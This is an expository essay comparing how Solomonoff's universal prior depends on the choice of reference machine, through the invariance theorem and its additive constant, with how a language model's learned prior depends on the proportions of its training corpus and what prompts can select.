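# How universal priors depend on the reference machine, and how language models' priors depend on the training corpus

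## Two sources of a prior: programs and training data

A prior is the set of probabilities that a predictor assigns to possible explanations before it sees the data. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s, gives some weight to every explanation that a computer program can express, and more weight to shorter programs. It therefore depends on the computer that runs the programs, because the same explanation may need a longer program on one computer than on another. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gets its prior from the text it is trained on. Some researchers treat the two dependences as one, with the training text in the role of an unusual computer.

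The sequence 1, 2, 4 could come from doubling each number, which makes the next number 8, or from adding 1, then 2, then 3, which makes it 7. Suppose two predictors, A and B, consider only these two rules, and A starts with probability 3/4 on doubling while B starts with 1/4. Both rules fit the three numbers perfectly, so seeing them doesn't change either predictor's probabilities. A therefore predicts 8 with probability 3/4, and B predicts it with probability 1/4. A and B have the same data and update in the same way, so their disagreement comes entirely from their priors.

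More data does not solve this in general. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in that range. Three observations show that it returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 at 0. Yet about 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and each possible value at 0 is returned by exactly one in nineteen of them. A predictor that starts with equal weight on every function therefore learns nothing about the value at 0, even if it observes all the other points. A cubic polynomial through the same three points returns 9 at 0, and a predictor can rate 0 as more likely than 9 only if it gave some functions more weight than others from the start.

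### Log loss and the cost of a prior

We can compare priors by their log loss, measured in bits. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that then occurred, its log loss on that symbol is −log2(p). The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 2 bits when p is 1/4. If 8 follows 1, 2, 4, then A's loss is about 0.42 bits and B's is 2. The probability ν(x) that a predictor ν gives to a whole sequence x is the product of its probabilities at each step. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the predictor's total log loss on x is log2(1/ν(x)).

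These bits are also the bits of a compressed file. The standard technique of arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as the symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, then repeats the process on that piece for the next symbol. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the example of the four letters AIXI. Its toy predictor gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The predictor then gives I a probability of 0.6, and the encoder narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36.

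At the end, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the whole sequence, and a decoder with the same predictor can recover the sequence from any number inside the interval. A narrower interval takes more binary digits to specify. With exact arithmetic, the code is less than two bits longer than the log loss, however long the sequence, so a predictor with low log loss compresses well.

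A predictor can also hedge among hypotheses by averaging them. Let ν1, ν2 and so on be hypotheses, each a predictor in its own right, and give them positive weights w1, w2 and so on that sum to at most 1. The mixture ξ gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w1·ν1(x) + w2·ν2(x) + …

As symbols arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what occurred, then rescales the weights. How much can the mixture lose by not knowing in advance which hypothesis to use? No term in the sum is negative, so for any single hypothesis ν with weight w,

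ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x), and therefore

log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/ν(x)) + log2(1/w).

The final term comes from the hypothesis's prior weight and is the most bits by which the mixture's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's. The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, and the derivation does not assume that ν is true or that the data are random.

Suppose a mixture gives equal weight, w = 1/1024, to 1,024 hypotheses, each of which repeats a different block of ten binary digits forever. Half of the hypotheses predict that the first digit is 0 and half predict 1, so the mixture loses one bit on that digit, which then rules out half of the hypotheses. The same happens with each of the next nine digits. One hypothesis then remains, and the mixture predicts every later digit with certainty. Its total loss is log₂(1/w) = 10 bits, which over a million digits averages a hundred-thousandth of a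 bit per digit.

The bound limits the total but not when the loss occurs. Suppose a mixture has two hypotheses, with weights 1/1024 and 1023/1024, and they make identical predictions for the first million symbols. If they then predict opposite symbols with certainty and the one with the smaller weight is right, all 10 bits of loss fall on that symbol. A mixture can therefore have a small average loss and still make a confident mistake. The bound guarantees nothing for a hypothesis with zero weight, because Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so no evidence can raise a weight of zero. The hypotheses with nonzero weight make up the prior's support.

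### The universal prior

Solomonoff's idea was to give everything computable a nonzero prior probability. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as a laptop can emulate an old games console. The reference machine, U, is the universal machine used to measure program lengths.

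The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly don't have low complexity, because fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings can have such a program. The universal prior adds up the contributions of all programs that print x, while K_U(x) depends only on the shortest.

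For that sum, it helps to have a machine that can keep printing indefinitely. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define a monotone machine as one with a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape, which both move in one direction, and a working tape that can move in both. The machine cannot erase its output, so further input can only extend it. If the input to a universal monotone machine U is a sequence of fair coin flips, the universal prior M_U(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M_U(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the programs whose output begins with x, excluding any that extend another such program. Short programs dominate the sum. The predicted probability that y follows x is M_U(xy)/M_U(x).

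M_U is also a mixture, so the bound above applies to it. To imitate another machine T, the universal machine first reads a code for T and then treats the rest of its input as T would. If that code has c bits, random input begins with it with probability 2^(−c). Wood and colleagues show that the sum can therefore be regrouped to make M_U a weighted average over all monotone machines, in which a machine with a c-bit code has weight 2^(−c). By the bound, predicting with M_U instead of a given hypothesis adds at most as many bits of log loss as the hypothesis's code has. For a hypothesis that takes 1,250 characters of eight bits each to write down, that is at most 10,000 bits in total, however long the sequence.

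The guarantee covers more than ordinary probability distributions. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M_U(x0) and M_U(x1) can add up to less than M_U(x). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe a rescaling that removes the shortfall and keeps the guarantee. A semimeasure is lower-semicomputable if some program can produce increasing estimates that approach its values from below, even if the program can never determine how close they are. One predictor dominates another if its probability for every string is at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's. M_U is universal in the exact sense that it dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure, a class that includes every computable probability distribution.

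M_U itself is only lower-semicomputable. If we run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) each time a new program of length ℓ prints x, the total rises towards M_U(x). But no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed x ever will, so we cannot compute how close the total is.

No program can compute M_U exactly. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to print, at every step, whichever digit M_U makes less likely. M_U would then lose at least one bit on every digit of an infinite sequence. But the program that prints the sequence has some finite length ℓ, so M_U can lose at most ℓ bits on it in total, which is a contradiction. Real hardware can therefore only approximate M_U.

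The subscript U indicates that the prior depends on the choice of reference machine. A different machine gives the same hypotheses different lengths, and so different weights, but the invariance theorem bounds the change in length by a constant that is the same for every string.

### The prior of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers first assemble a corpus of web pages, books, program code and other data, in proportions that they decide. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in passages from the corpus, given the tokens before it. An optimisation procedure computes the log loss and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower that loss slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Delétang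 and colleagues point out that, because log loss is code length, minimising it is also what one would do to compress the corpus as far as possible.

When training ends, the parameters stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to a prompt. If a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the French word for the fourth becomes far more probable than it would have been without the three examples. This adaptation is called in-context learning, and it happens within the computation that the network performs on the prompt. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe two nested processes: a slow one that changes parameters across many tasks during training, and a fast one that adapts to a single task as the text comes in. In the ideal case, they note, the trained model predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture would,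 with weights equal to the frequencies of the tasks in training.

On this account, the prompt is the evidence and the corpus supplies the prior. A model's learned prior is the set of probabilities it gives to continuations before the prompt has supplied evidence about its source. If the whole prompt is 1, 2, 4, the model's choice between 8 and 7 depends largely on how often each kind of sequence appeared in training. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on selected conversations and tasks, which shifts the probabilities. The corpus's mix of web pages, books and code reflects what people have written, what developers could obtain and what they found to work, and was not derived from a principle of inference.

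### The claim

Both priors depend on a choice someone made before the evidence arrived. For a universal prior, it is the choice of reference machine, and for a language model's prior, it is the choice of training corpus. Are these the same kind of choice?

Several recent works come close to saying so. Ebtekar and colleagues give the reference machine an extra tape that holds information already available, such as a snapshot of the web. If *Hamlet* is on the tape, a program that prints the play needs to specify little more than where to find it. To describe a pretrained model, they suggest putting the training data or the trained parameters on the tape. Li and Teng treat a change of reference machine as a special case of a change in the distribution of training tasks. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, propose collecting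 vast and diverse data "instead of worrying about the choice of UTM" (universal Turing machine), and describe the result as training on a "highly biased but approximately universal" distribution. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, go further and present minimising prediction loss as a computational approximation to Solomonoff's prior.

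None of these works sets the claim out in separate steps. It has three premises, which can fail independently:

1. A corpus is a choice of machine. For a given corpus there is some universal machine U whose prior M_U agrees with the learned prior. This fails if training leaves some computable source with no weight at all, since every universal machine gives all of them some.

2. It is a very large choice. In bits, the machine that corresponds to a corpus lies much further from a compact, general-purpose machine than two such machines lie from each other.

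3. It is not neutral. A neutral prior favours no hypothesis for a reason unconnected with evidence, and the contents of a corpus depend partly on copyright, fashion and convenience. The exact meaning of "neutral" is in dispute, however, and an ordinary reference machine may fail the test as well.

If the premises hold, a language model approximates universal induction in the ordinary sense, relative to an unusual reference machine. Its weakness on subjects far from its corpus would then reflect a large but finite penalty from its prior, which a long enough prompt would overcome. If the first premise fails, some computable sources may lie outside the model's support, and even an arbitrarily long prompt might not be enough for the model to predict them well.

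## The invariance theorem and its additive constant

The invariance theorem holds because a universal machine can run another machine's programs if an interpreter is placed before each one. The interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program, which limits how much two universal priors can differ.

### Statement and proof

Suppose that machine U has an interpreter r of c bits for machine V, so that U(rp) = V(p) for every program p. Then, for every string x,

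K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, and

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·M_V(x).

To prove the inequality for program lengths, let p be the shortest program that makes V print x. The combined program rp makes U print x and has K_V(x) + c bits. U's shortest program for x may be shorter than rp, but it can't be longer.

The inequality for priors holds because M_U is a mixture in which M_V has weight 2^(−c), the probability that random input begins with r. The other terms are nonnegative, so M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·M_V(x). M_U's total log loss on any sequence therefore exceeds M_V's by at most c bits. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, derive the inequality for priors directly from U(rp) = V(p).

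The number c is the additive constant. If V is also universal, it has an interpreter for U, whose length c′ may differ from c, and by the same argument K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + c′. So K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most the larger of c and c′ for every x.

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the string x. If c could vary with x, the theorem would be trivial, because any two finite program lengths differ by a finite amount. No single value of c works for every pair of machines.

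Gács and Vitányi trace the theorem to a technical report Solomonoff wrote in November 1960. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) discusses how far the predictions are independent of the Turing machine, and acknowledges that the paper contains few rigorous results. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff proved that the length of the shortest code is independent of the machine up to an additive constant, but used this result only as a step towards a theory of prediction.

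Andrei Kolmogorov reached the theorem independently, while looking for a definition of the information in a single object. He called it the "Fundamental theorem" in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968), which first appeared in Russian in 1965. The proof starts from a universal function, which can compute any other computable function when given that function's index number n. A program for the universal function is a pair (n, q), where n selects a function to use as the method of description and q is a program for it. The pair is longer than q only by the bits needed to write n, and these don't depend on the object that q describes.

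Gács and Vitányi name Gregory Chaitin as a third inventor of the field. In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, Chaitin (1966) treats the rule table of a Turing machine as the program and asks how large a table a given sequence requires. Renaming a table's rows doesn't change what the machine does, so many tables are equivalent. For a machine with M tape symbols, Chaitin shows that at least 1/M of the bits in a large table are redundant, and describes a new format that removes them. With three symbols, the new format saves a third of the program.

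That saving grows with the length of the program, so no additive constant can cover it. According to *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach* (2010), the complexity of a string under an arbitrary method of description "depends strongly" on the method. The invariance theorem requires a machine that can accept an interpreter followed by another machine's unaltered program. Chaitin's original format doesn't allow this. The program would have to be rewritten as table entries, with an overhead proportional to its length.

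### A machine built around one string

An example shows what the constant measures. Let s be a string of bits recording 1,000 coin flips, and let V be a machine built from U that starts by reading the first bit of its input. If that bit is 0, V prints s and stops. If it is 1, V runs U on the rest of the input.

For every string except s, the shortest program is exactly one bit longer on V than on U, while the shortest program for s almost certainly shrinks from about 1,000 bits to one. This can reverse which of two strings is simpler. If a string of a thousand zeros takes 50 bits on U, it takes 51 on V, so it is far simpler than s on U but more complex than s on V.

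The constant for translating programs from U to V is one bit, because V runs any program for U that is preceded by a 1. The constant from V to U is about 1,000 bits, because U's interpreter for V has to contain s. If that interpreter had only 500 bits, U could print s from 501 bits by reading the interpreter and then V's program 0, but U has no program for s much shorter than 1,000 bits. If s had a million random bits, the constant would be about a million, so no single value of c works for every pair of machines.

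The constant can be large even when two machines assign very different complexities to only a few strings. Here it comes entirely from s, and all other program lengths differ by one bit. Even a copy of s with one digit changed still needs a program of about 1,000 bits on V, because V can print s but can't use it inside another program. A machine like the one Ebtekar and colleagues describe, with s on an extra tape, could print the altered copy from a short program that specifies which digit to change.

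The two machines also make different predictions. Suppose that a sequence matches s for ten digits and differs at the eleventh, and that U gives each digit a probability of 1/2. Half of all random inputs make V print s, so V loses only about 1 bit over the first ten digits, while U loses 10. V then gives the next digit of s a probability close to 1, so it loses about 11 bits on the eleventh digit, while U loses 1. V's total loss is 12 bits and U's is 11, and this one-bit difference is the most the theorem allows.

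By the same method, we can build a universal machine that predicts any continuation we choose for a short string. Let V run U only if its input begins with ten 1s, and let it print 1, 2, 4, 5 on any other input. The probability that a random input does not begin with ten 1s is 1023/1024. After 1, 2, 4, the prior M_V therefore gives 5 a probability of at least 0.999, although neither doubling nor adding 1, 2 and 3 would produce it. V is still universal, and U's programs need only ten more bits to run on it. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, a program that translates one language into another.

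### Dominance and three classes of machine

The inequality M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·M_V(x) means that M_U dominates M_V, with 2^(−c) as the fixed fraction. If both machines are universal, each prior dominates the other, so the ratio of the probabilities they give a string stays within fixed limits, however long the string is.

A prior is universal in the exact sense only if it dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure, including those defined without reference to a machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) covers these with a result of Wood and colleagues. Apart from a technicality about the empty string, every lower-semicomputable semimeasure gives the output probabilities of some monotone machine that reads random bits. The prior of a machine with an interpreter for every monotone machine therefore dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure. Gács and Vitányi credit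 the dominance result to Leonid Levin.

Researchers have used the word "universal" for several properties of machines, and Young distinguishes three:

- A machine is surjective if, for every finite string, some input makes the machine print it. Its prior then gives every string a positive probability.
- A machine is optimal if its prior dominates the prior of every machine. This is universality in the exact sense.
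- A machine is universal by adjunction if it has an interpreter for every machine, so that for each V there is some r with U(rp) = V(p) for every p.

By the invariance theorem, every machine that is universal by adjunction is optimal. Every optimal machine is surjective, because its prior dominates a prior that is positive everywhere. Gács and Vitányi use "optimal" for the machines Young calls universal by adjunction. The reference machines in the earlier definition of M_U are also universal by adjunction.

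The identity machine, which copies its input to its output, is surjective but not optimal. It can print any string, and random input gives each string of n digits a probability of 2^(−n). A machine that prints zeros forever gives n zeros a probability of 1. The ratio of the identity machine's probability to this one is 2^(−n), which falls below any fixed fraction as n grows. As a predictor, the identity machine gives each possible next digit a probability of 1/2 regardless of the earlier digits, even after a million zeros.

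A machine can also be optimal without being universal by adjunction. Young's example always begins by printing a 0 or a 1, each with probability 1/2. Such a machine can read one bit, print it, and then run U on the rest of the input without showing U's output. If U's output starts with the printed digit, the machine prints the rest of that output. Otherwise, it prints nothing more. The machine's prior is exactly half of M_U for every string of two or more digits, so it dominates everything M_U dominates.

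But this machine can't imitate one that never prints anything. A machine that is universal by adjunction has an interpreter for that silent machine, so a fixed fraction of random inputs makes it print nothing. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 as the first digit therefore add up to less than 1, whereas in Young's example they add up to exactly 1.

These distinctions affect the premise that a corpus is a choice of machine. A language model that gives every string a positive probability might still resemble the identity machine, which never learns from a run of zeros. The bounds on log loss need only dominance, so they could hold for a prior even if no machine that is universal by adjunction had exactly that prior. Young notes that no general procedure can decide whether a given machine has any of the three properties, so they have to be proved for each machine individually.

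### Convergence on long sequences

Dominance also makes a universal prior's predictions converge to those of any computable probability distribution μ that generates the data. It implies that M_U's total log loss on any sequence exceeds μ's by at most K_U(μ) bits, where K_U(μ) is the length of U's shortest code for a machine that produces μ.

Now average this excess loss over the sequences that μ generates. The average is a sum with one term per digit, and each term depends on how far M_U's prediction of that digit is from μ's. For each possible symbol, take the difference between the two probabilities and square it, then add the squares. In units of natural logarithms, where one bit is ln 2 or about 0.69, the expected excess loss on a digit is at least as large as this squared distance. The total of the expected squared distances, over an infinite sequence, is therefore at most

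K_U(μ)·ln 2.

Hutter gives this bound and shows that M_U's predictions converge to μ's with probability 1.

For a binary source with a code of 100 bits, the total is at most about 69.3. A digit on which M_U's probabilities are wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.02 to the total, since the squared error is counted once for 0 and once for 1. The expected number of such digits in the infinite sequence is therefore less than 3,500.

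Solomonoff didn't have this result when he proposed the universal prior. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalls that in 1968 he reviewed a paper by David Willis. Willis had shown that the ratio of the correct probability to the estimated one approaches 1 on average, but individual ratios could still be very large or very small. Solomonoff strengthened this into a bound on the sum of the squared errors and published it in 1978.

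The source may be partly random. Gács and Vitányi describe a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. M_U's probability for the correct digit approaches 1 on the even-numbered digits, and its probabilities approach 1/2 on the odd-numbered digits.

If V is another universal machine, M_V also converges to μ with probability 1, so all universal priors agree in the limit on data from a computable source. But changing the machine can lengthen the code for μ by as much as the additive constant, and the bound on total error rises in proportion to the added length. For a binary source, a constant of 1,000 bits allows about 35,000 more digits on which the probabilities are wrong by more than 0.1.

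The bound doesn't apply if the source is not computable, for example when a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can calculate. Hutter shows that M_U still does well here if some computable predictor does. For the coin, Laplace's rule predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, and this approaches the true probability. M_U's expected log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of the rule's code, up to a further constant, so M_U also learns the coin's bias.

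Gács and Vitányi point out that the proof of convergence uses only dominance. It therefore works for a mixture over any countable list of sources that includes the true one. M_U's list contains every computable source, and no computable predictor is guaranteed to converge for all of them.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem puts no upper limit on c. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one method of programming without "explicit arbitrariness", but he expected "reasonable" methods to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. On that assumption, he wrote, the complexity of *War and Peace* is effectively unique. Experiments in which people guessed how literary texts continue had given upper estimates of roughly one bit per character. At that rate, a novel of a million characters has a complexity of about a million bits, and a difference of 300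 bits is 0.03% of the total.

That was a judgement about which machines people would choose, and the theorem does not imply it. Hutter is more permissive and counts 100 as a reasonable size for the constant, "maybe even" 2^30, but not 2^500. An interpreter of 2^30 bits would fill about 134 megabytes, far more than the text of any novel. With a constant that large, the theorem would allow *War and Peace* to have a very low complexity on one machine and a complexity close to the full length of its text on another.

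The theorem also guarantees nothing useful for short data. On an ordinary machine, any string of 20 binary digits has a program only slightly longer than 20 bits that just lists the digits. A bound that allows program lengths to differ by 500 bits between machines can't distinguish between such strings. Kolmogorov considered it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100, and meant the theorem for quantities so large that the constant is negligible. Convergence doesn't help either, since it concerns the limit and we can't tell how much of a predictor's total error is still to come.

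Solomonoff came to see the dependence on the machine as a "Necessary Feature", because choosing the machine lets a user build existing knowledge into the prior. He called it a half-truth that one universal prior serves for every problem, since such a prior works for all of them but its errors shrink very slowly on most. He advised extending the machine's instruction set with functions that seem relevant to the problem, which makes programs that use them shorter. If the functions are irrelevant, convergence is slow but still happens.

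Hutter suggests two other ways to supply such knowledge. One is an extra input tape, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose. The other is to put the knowledge before the new data and have M_U predict the continuation of the whole text. Even a short set of observations then comes at the end of a long sequence, so the choice between reasonable machines affects the prediction less.

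## How a training corpus sets the weights of a learned prior

Li and Teng note that an ideally trained model predicts like a mixture over tasks, with each task weighted by its frequency in training. This follows from minimising log loss.

### Training as fitting a mixture

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive this result for an idealised form of training. Each training sequence arises in two steps. First, the training procedure picks a source τ with probability ψ(τ). A source is any rule or random process that produces sequences. The source then produces a sequence x with probability τ(x), and the network receives x without a label for its source. Overall, x turns up with probability

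ξ(x) = ψ(τ1)·τ1(x) + ψ(τ2)·τ2(x) + …

This is a mixture of the sources, with the frequencies ψ as prior weights.

Let π be any other predictor. Averaged over the training sequences, its log loss exceeds that of ξ by the sum, over all x, of

ξ(x)·log2(ξ(x)/π(x)).

This sum can't be negative, because ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, with equality only at y = 1. If we set y = π(x)/ξ(x), multiply both sides by ξ(x) and add up over all x, we find that the sum of ξ(x)·ln(π(x)/ξ(x)) is at most the total of π minus the total of ξ, which is at most zero. Inverting the fraction reverses the sign, so the original sum is at least zero. Equality requires π(x) = ξ(x) for every x, so only the mixture itself has the lowest loss.

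Suppose that three quarters of the training sequences that begin 1, 2, 4 continue with 8 and the rest continue with 7. A network that gives 8 a probability of 3/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. With a probability of 1/2 the average loss would be 1 bit, and with 0.99 it would be 1.67 bits, because each 7 would then produce a large loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards 3/4, which makes it predictor A from the example at the start. A corpus with the opposite proportions would produce predictor B.

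A predictor that assigns the same probabilities as ξ to whole sequences also assigns the same probabilities to each next symbol. Its predictions therefore update by Bayes' rule as a prompt comes in, although the training procedure doesn't explicitly include the rule.

Ortega and colleagues treat the universal prior as a special case in which the sources are programs for a universal machine and a program of ℓ bits has frequency 2^(−ℓ). They also note that the best possible code describes a source with frequency ψ in log2(1/ψ) bits. A source that generates one in every 1,024 training sequences therefore has the same weight as a ten-bit program, and doubling its frequency is like shortening the program by one bit.

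Frequency and program length can rank the same hypotheses very differently. No short program on a compact machine prints the text of a popular software licence, so a universal prior gives the text a code length of thousands of bits. In a learned prior, the code length depends on how many copies the corpus contains. Ortega and colleagues suggest that a learner can acquire even a preference for simple continuations, such as 5 after 1, 2, 3, 4, by training on many sequences.

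### Paying off a low frequency

Suppose two sources produce similar documents, and the rarer one produces 0.1% of them. Its prior probability corresponds to a code length of log2(1000), or about 10 bits. Suppose also that a prompt from the rarer source supplies half a bit of evidence per symbol, meaning that this source gives each symbol, on average, about 1.41 times the probability that the other source does.

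The odds in favor of the rare source start at 1 to 999. After 10 symbols, the evidence has multiplied them by 32, which gives the rare source a probability of about 3%. After 20 symbols, the factor is 1,024 and the probability is just over 50%. After 40 symbols, the probability is 99.9%.

The number of symbols needed depends on the logarithm of the rare source's share of the corpus, so large changes in the corpus can have small effects on it. If developers doubled that share to 0.2%, the source would overtake its rival after 18 symbols instead of 20. It would need 40 if its share were one in a million, but would never overtake its rival if its share were zero.

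### How developers set the frequencies

The frequencies in ψ are those of the training sequences, which can differ greatly from the frequencies on the web or in the world. Every step in preparing a corpus alters them. A crawler that never reaches a site leaves out whatever appears only there. A quality filter that discards half of the documents of one kind, and nothing else, lowers that kind's log weight by about one bit. If a text appears 1,024 times and deduplication (the removal of repeated text) leaves one copy, the text's log weight falls by 10 bits. Showing the network a document four times instead of once raises the document's log weight by two bits.

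Developers also set proportions by hand. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3, Wikipedia makes up about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, or 0.6%. OpenAI raised its share to 3% of the tokens used in training. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the available tokens and 60% of those used in training. Training went through Wikipedia about three times and covered less than half of the web text. On a base-2 log scale, Wikipedia's share rose by about 2.3 bits and the web pages' share fell by about 0.5 bits. OpenAI said it changed the proportions because it considered some of the datasets to be of higher quality.

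Extra passes over a document and extra documents of the same kind both give more weight to that kind of text, but extra passes also favour the document's exact wording. The prior also depends on how the text is arranged. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites work by Chan and colleagues in which networks learned to adapt to their context only if the training data had certain properties. One was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then not for a long while.

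### Conditions for the result

The derivation identifies the best predictor, but a real network may not match it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) state that a network can do so only if some setting of its parameters reproduces the mixture's predictions and training finds that setting. The first condition requires memory. If half of the training sequences contain only heads and half only tails, then after one flip the mixture assigns probability 1 to the same result on every later flip. A network that couldn't use earlier flips would keep assigning heads a probability of 1/2, however many parameters it had.

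The derivation also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh sequences, but a corpus is a finite list of documents. If a corpus has a million different documents, the predictor with the lowest loss on that list gives each one a probability of one in a million and all other text zero, which makes it useless on anything new. A network that generalises must therefore treat the documents as samples from broader sources, and the list alone does not determine which sources. The same problem arises in the example from Ebtekar and colleagues, where 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations. The network's architecture and the optimisation procedure have to determine what the list leaves open.

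*Algorithmic Compression* gives three reasons a trained network can depart from the ideal mixture: limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation. It cites a study by Falck and colleagues that found systematic departures from Bayesian updating in large language models.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the effect of capacity by changing a corpus in controlled ways. They trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. Each example paired two tokens from a set of 100 with an answer. In one task, the answer depended on the two tokens' places in a hidden order. In the other, the answer was their sum in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The researchers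 held back half of the possible examples to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised cases.

The researchers varied how often tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples in each batch (the passages the network processes in one training step) to one example every ten batches. The models learned frequent tasks before rare ones, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. In an ideal mixture, even the lowest frequency would put a source at a disadvantage of only about 25 bits, which a prompt with enough examples could overcome. But a source can be too rare for a small network to learn at all.

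Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that has room for a fixed number of features. The best such network keeps the features with the highest scores, where a feature's score is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. A wider network can keep more of the features that matter only for rare tasks.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models learned the task less well, even though the overall frequency was the same. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which updates for common text overwrite what the network has just learned about the rare task. Larger models retained more between insertions. The mixture result doesn't account for this effect, because ψ records only how often a source appears. The largest model had 4 billion parameters,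 so we can't determine from this experiment how rare a source must be before a current frontier model misses it.

### What a prompt can select

A prompt cannot adapt even an ideal mixture to every target. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, examine when a prompt can make such a mixture predict as well as a predictor designed for a particular target. If the target is a single source with positive weight, a suitable prompt always exists, because a long enough sample from the source moves nearly all the weight to it. If the source has zero weight and behaves differently from everything in the mixture, no prompt can select it.

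The condition about behaviour matters when, for example, a network trains on coins whose probability of heads can be any number from 0 to 1. No single value has positive weight, but a prompt can concentrate the weight close enough to 0.2 for practical purposes. Nobody has a list of the sources in a language model's mixture. Genewein and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to say which tasks are new in the relevant sense, especially since large models can carry out sophisticated algorithms within a prompt.

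A prompt can also fail when every source has some weight. Suppose the target is a bag of two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8, and each new sequence uses one of them at random. The ideal predictor starts with half its weight on each coin. A mixture that starts with equal weight on coins of every bias can't reach this state, because each flip in the prompt multiplies a coin's weight by that coin's probability of producing the flip. This always leaves the weights with a single peak.

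Genewein and colleagues checked this with two kinds of small network. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can look back at all earlier symbols. An LSTM, an older design, reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. The researchers trained both on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, then searched for the best six-symbol prompt for each target.

For a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads, none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts made the networks predict optimally. Six flips are too few to bring even an exact Bayesian predictor to 0.2. Such a predictor, which follows Laplace's rule here, would begin at 0.125 after six tails and at 0.25 after five tails and a head. The researchers got better predictions with a "soft" prompt, a series of vectors that need not correspond to any symbols. With the bag of two coins, even soft prompts did not produce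 optimal predictions, and lengthening them to 25 vectors didn't help. Several methods that retrained the networks' parameters succeeded.

A universal prior doesn't have this limitation, because it gives weight to every computable source, including one that keeps drawing coins from the bag. Genewein and colleagues describe a prompt made of successively longer runs, each from a newly drawn coin. After enough runs, the universal prior predicts the next one as a new draw from the bag. But the prompt may have to be extremely long, and nobody knows whether a short one always exists.

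### Architecture and post-training

The corpus constrains a network only on inputs that could occur in training. If ξ gives a prompt zero probability, the network's predictions after that prompt never affect its training loss, so they depend on the architecture and on how training happened to go. *Algorithmic Compression* describes networks that had matched an exact Bayesian algorithm on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols from the same kinds of source, the exact algorithm still worked and the LSTMs became somewhat worse, but the Transformers failed badly. A likely reason is that the Transformers had not been trained on the codes that mark such late positions.

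Part of a Transformer's ability to learn from context comes from its architecture, even before training. Genewein and colleagues took a Transformer with random parameters and tuned only a soft prompt. The model came close to the ideal predictor for random coins over the 50 flips they had tuned the prompt for, then quickly got worse. The same method had little effect on an untrained LSTM. *Algorithmic Compression* describes it as an open question whether language models succeed on unfamiliar tasks mainly because of their broad corpora or because of their architecture.

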